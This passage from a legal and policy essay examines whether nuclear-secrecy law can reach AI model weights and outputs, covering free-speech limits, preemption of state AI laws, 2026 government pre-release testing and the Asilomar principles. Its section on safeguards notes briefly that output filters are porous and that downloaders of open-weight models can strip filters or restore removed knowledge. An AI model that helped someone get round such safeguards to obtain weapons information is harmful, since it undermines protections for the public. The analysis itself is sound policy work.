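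Their theory works best for a model that has memorised a secret document. It works badly for a model that can work out the contents by reasoning, since by that standard a talented physicist would be Restricted Data too. And if parameters are secret because they contain unconfirmed accounts from the public internet, then a search engine's index is also secret. Zhang and Henderson suggest that perhaps only the parameters responsible for the nuclear information would be secret, but developers can't reliably identify those.

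Free-speech law would also complicate any government attempt to suppress parameters. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably does not protect parameters as speech, because they are instructions to a machine and people do not use them to exchange ideas. They draw on a 1990s case in which an academic named Bernstein won protection for an encryption program he wanted to teach and publish. In their reading, the appeal court distinguished such readable code from code meant only for machines. A government lawyer who used this argument would have to say that publishing parameters communicates a secret to people but is not speech. These claims are compatible, since handing someone a locked safe can deliver a document without saying anything, but they are awkward to defend together. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether parameters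 are protected and recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections regardless.

### What could a judge order?

Only the Attorney General can start a court case under the Act, according to the U.S. Code. Zhang and Henderson add that officials who suspected a model of revealing secrets could first subpoena the developer to evaluate the model's outputs. The Attorney General could then ask for an injunction, and a judge could order a company to filter or withdraw a model on its own servers. With an open-weight model, the order would have to come before release, because developers lose control of parameters once they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

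A court order blocking AI output before its release raises the problem of prior restraint. Warren's preliminary order did not settle that problem, and it binds no other court. If AI output is speech, the government would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test by showing that release would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

Many legal writers think AI output is speech, or close to it. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as the amplified speech of the person using the model. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on the public's right to receive information and the developer's right to make editorial choices, such as selecting training data. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) argues that the government should have to prove that any rule aimed at language models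 serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. Bet On It's *LLMs and SCOTUS* lists Henderson himself among the scholars who broadly agree that the Constitution protects AI output.

Courts sometimes let the government restrict protected speech. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group from teaching designated terrorist organisations even peaceful ways to resolve conflict. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. In 2008 a trial judge refused to dismiss the indictment of an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, despite the engineer's argument that code is speech. A narrow law against helping people build weapons might therefore survive a challenge that would defeat an order blocking a model's release.

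The Act could probably apply to a person who knowingly published a real secret that a model had produced. The case against a developer whose model had recombined public accounts would be much weaker, because the government would rely on an untested theory at almost every step.

### Could federal law displace state law?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for mass casualties from nuclear, biological or chemical weapons if their models had supplied the information. The governor vetoed it. According to Zhang and Henderson, the bill covered only information that was new or not public, whereas the Atomic Energy Act has no general exception for information that is already published.

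Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act might have displaced part of the bill anyway. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and sometimes Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room to legislate, which lawyers call field preemption. Zhang and Henderson think nuclear secrets may be such a subject, partly because the Act has no savings clause, a provision that preserves other laws.

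But the Act contains something that looks rather like one, a provision in the U.S. Code that the secrecy offences "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws". Congress may have meant only other federal laws, such as the Espionage Act, so the provision weakens their premise without settling the question. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court also held that a nuclear company could owe punitive damages under state law, even though regulating nuclear safety is a federal matter. SB 1047 likewise relied on liability after the harm. A state law that specified which nuclear facts developers must suppress would be easier to challenge, because it would create a second secrecy system alongside the federal one.

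Even if Zhang and Henderson are right, the Act would displace only the nuclear parts of state AI laws, leaving the parts on biology and chemistry unaffected. Politicians have tried to displace much more. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a moratorium on almost all state regulation of AI, but Congress later removed the moratorium, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. Republicans tried again that November. In December President Trump issued an order that sought to supersede state laws his administration considered restrictive, according to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*. His next major order on AI, in June 2026, did not address the subject, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

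### Government access before release

Zhang and Henderson want the government to tell developers at what point a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy and how to test for it. They worry that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for the smaller ones that will follow.

The 2026 arrangements don't meet this request. Early in the year, the Commerce Department announced agreements with leading developers to test models before release (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). In June, the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) called for a voluntary framework under which developers can let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a secret benchmark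 of their "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at weapon physics would not qualify. The order doesn't mention nuclear weapons or give the Department of Energy a named role.

The order also disclaims any power to require a licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request until officials approved a broad launch. The left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), both concluded that the voluntary system works as a licensing system in practice. The government had taken the two Anthropic models off the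 market within days without using the Atomic Energy Act or proving that anything was Restricted Data.

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. The framework may include tests on nuclear topics, but a small developer can't prepare for a test it doesn't know about.

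### What the Asilomar Principles ask of developers

In April 2026 more than 100 experts from universities, governments and the AI industry met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The organisers then published seven principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). Under the fourth, developers should assess new capabilities before release, consider whether a model lowers practical barriers to weapons or changes anyone's incentives to seek them, and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. The fifth covers using AI to monitor nuclear and biological activities, which should not disclose sensitive information or produce tools that help proliferators hide.

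These requests are broader than the June order because they cover nuclear and biological risks as well as hacking, but they are only requests. The organisers adopted the principles themselves, set no thresholds and named nobody to enforce them. They did not explain how a company without security clearances should assess the weapons information in a model, and they included no specific rule for open-weight models. The sixth principle, which is the most useful for nuclear weapons, is to pair restrictions on dangerous capabilities with efforts to reduce the incentives to acquire them, so that policy does not depend on keeping information scarce.

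### What each measure can stop

No measure can make source material secret again once it is public, but some can reduce the help that a model adds.

| Measure | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | A model repeating particular documents from memory | A user pasting in the same documents, or a model finding them online or working out the answer |
| Filtering output | Tutoring and checking of calculations by a model on a company's servers | Questions that look harmless, or use of another model |
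| Government testing before release | The release of a model that reveals something only cleared experts would recognise | Use of public facts, or of models that nobody submits for testing |
| Limits on open weights | Unmonitored use of a new model on private computers | Use of copies already downloaded or of foreign models |
| Controls on material | A group that has the information but no uranium or plutonium | A state that makes its own material in secret, or a thief who evades the guards |

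The advantage of filtering training data over other measures aimed at models is that its effect lasts after an open-weight model is released. Someone who downloads the model can remove an output filter, but has to put missing knowledge back, which is not very hard with public documents. Developers also can't tell which passages are the most sensitive, so a cautious developer might remove everything about nuclear physics, which would make the model worse for students and reactor engineers.

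An output filter such as Anthropic's can interrupt a long conversation in which a model explains, corrects and calculates. Zhang and Henderson call such safeguards "fairly porous". The filter is still useful if it makes a serious user take more risks or use a worse model.

Of the measures in the table, only testing by cleared experts could detect a real secret in a model's answers. It does little about public material, because the testers would find only what they expected.

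Limits on open weights would address the biggest gap in output filtering, and the Centre for Future Generations suggests that developers might one day give some parameters only to verified users. Thorlin's *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) finds little legal room for such limits. There is little political room either, since more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, have signed a letter defending open weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which describes the letter, notes that the best open-weight models are Chinese. An American limit would prevent little if a Chinese model offered the same help.

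Because models can reconstruct so much from public sources, Zhang and Henderson end by doubting whether restricting information is the right approach and suggest focusing on later stages. For nuclear weapons, that mainly means controlling fissile material. Guards, inspections and export controls work the same way whether someone learned about bombs from a chatbot, a library or a spy, and they avoid the constitutional problem because they don't restrict speech. They are weakest against a government that builds its own plants in secret, which is also the case where Allison and Herzog fear AI will help most.
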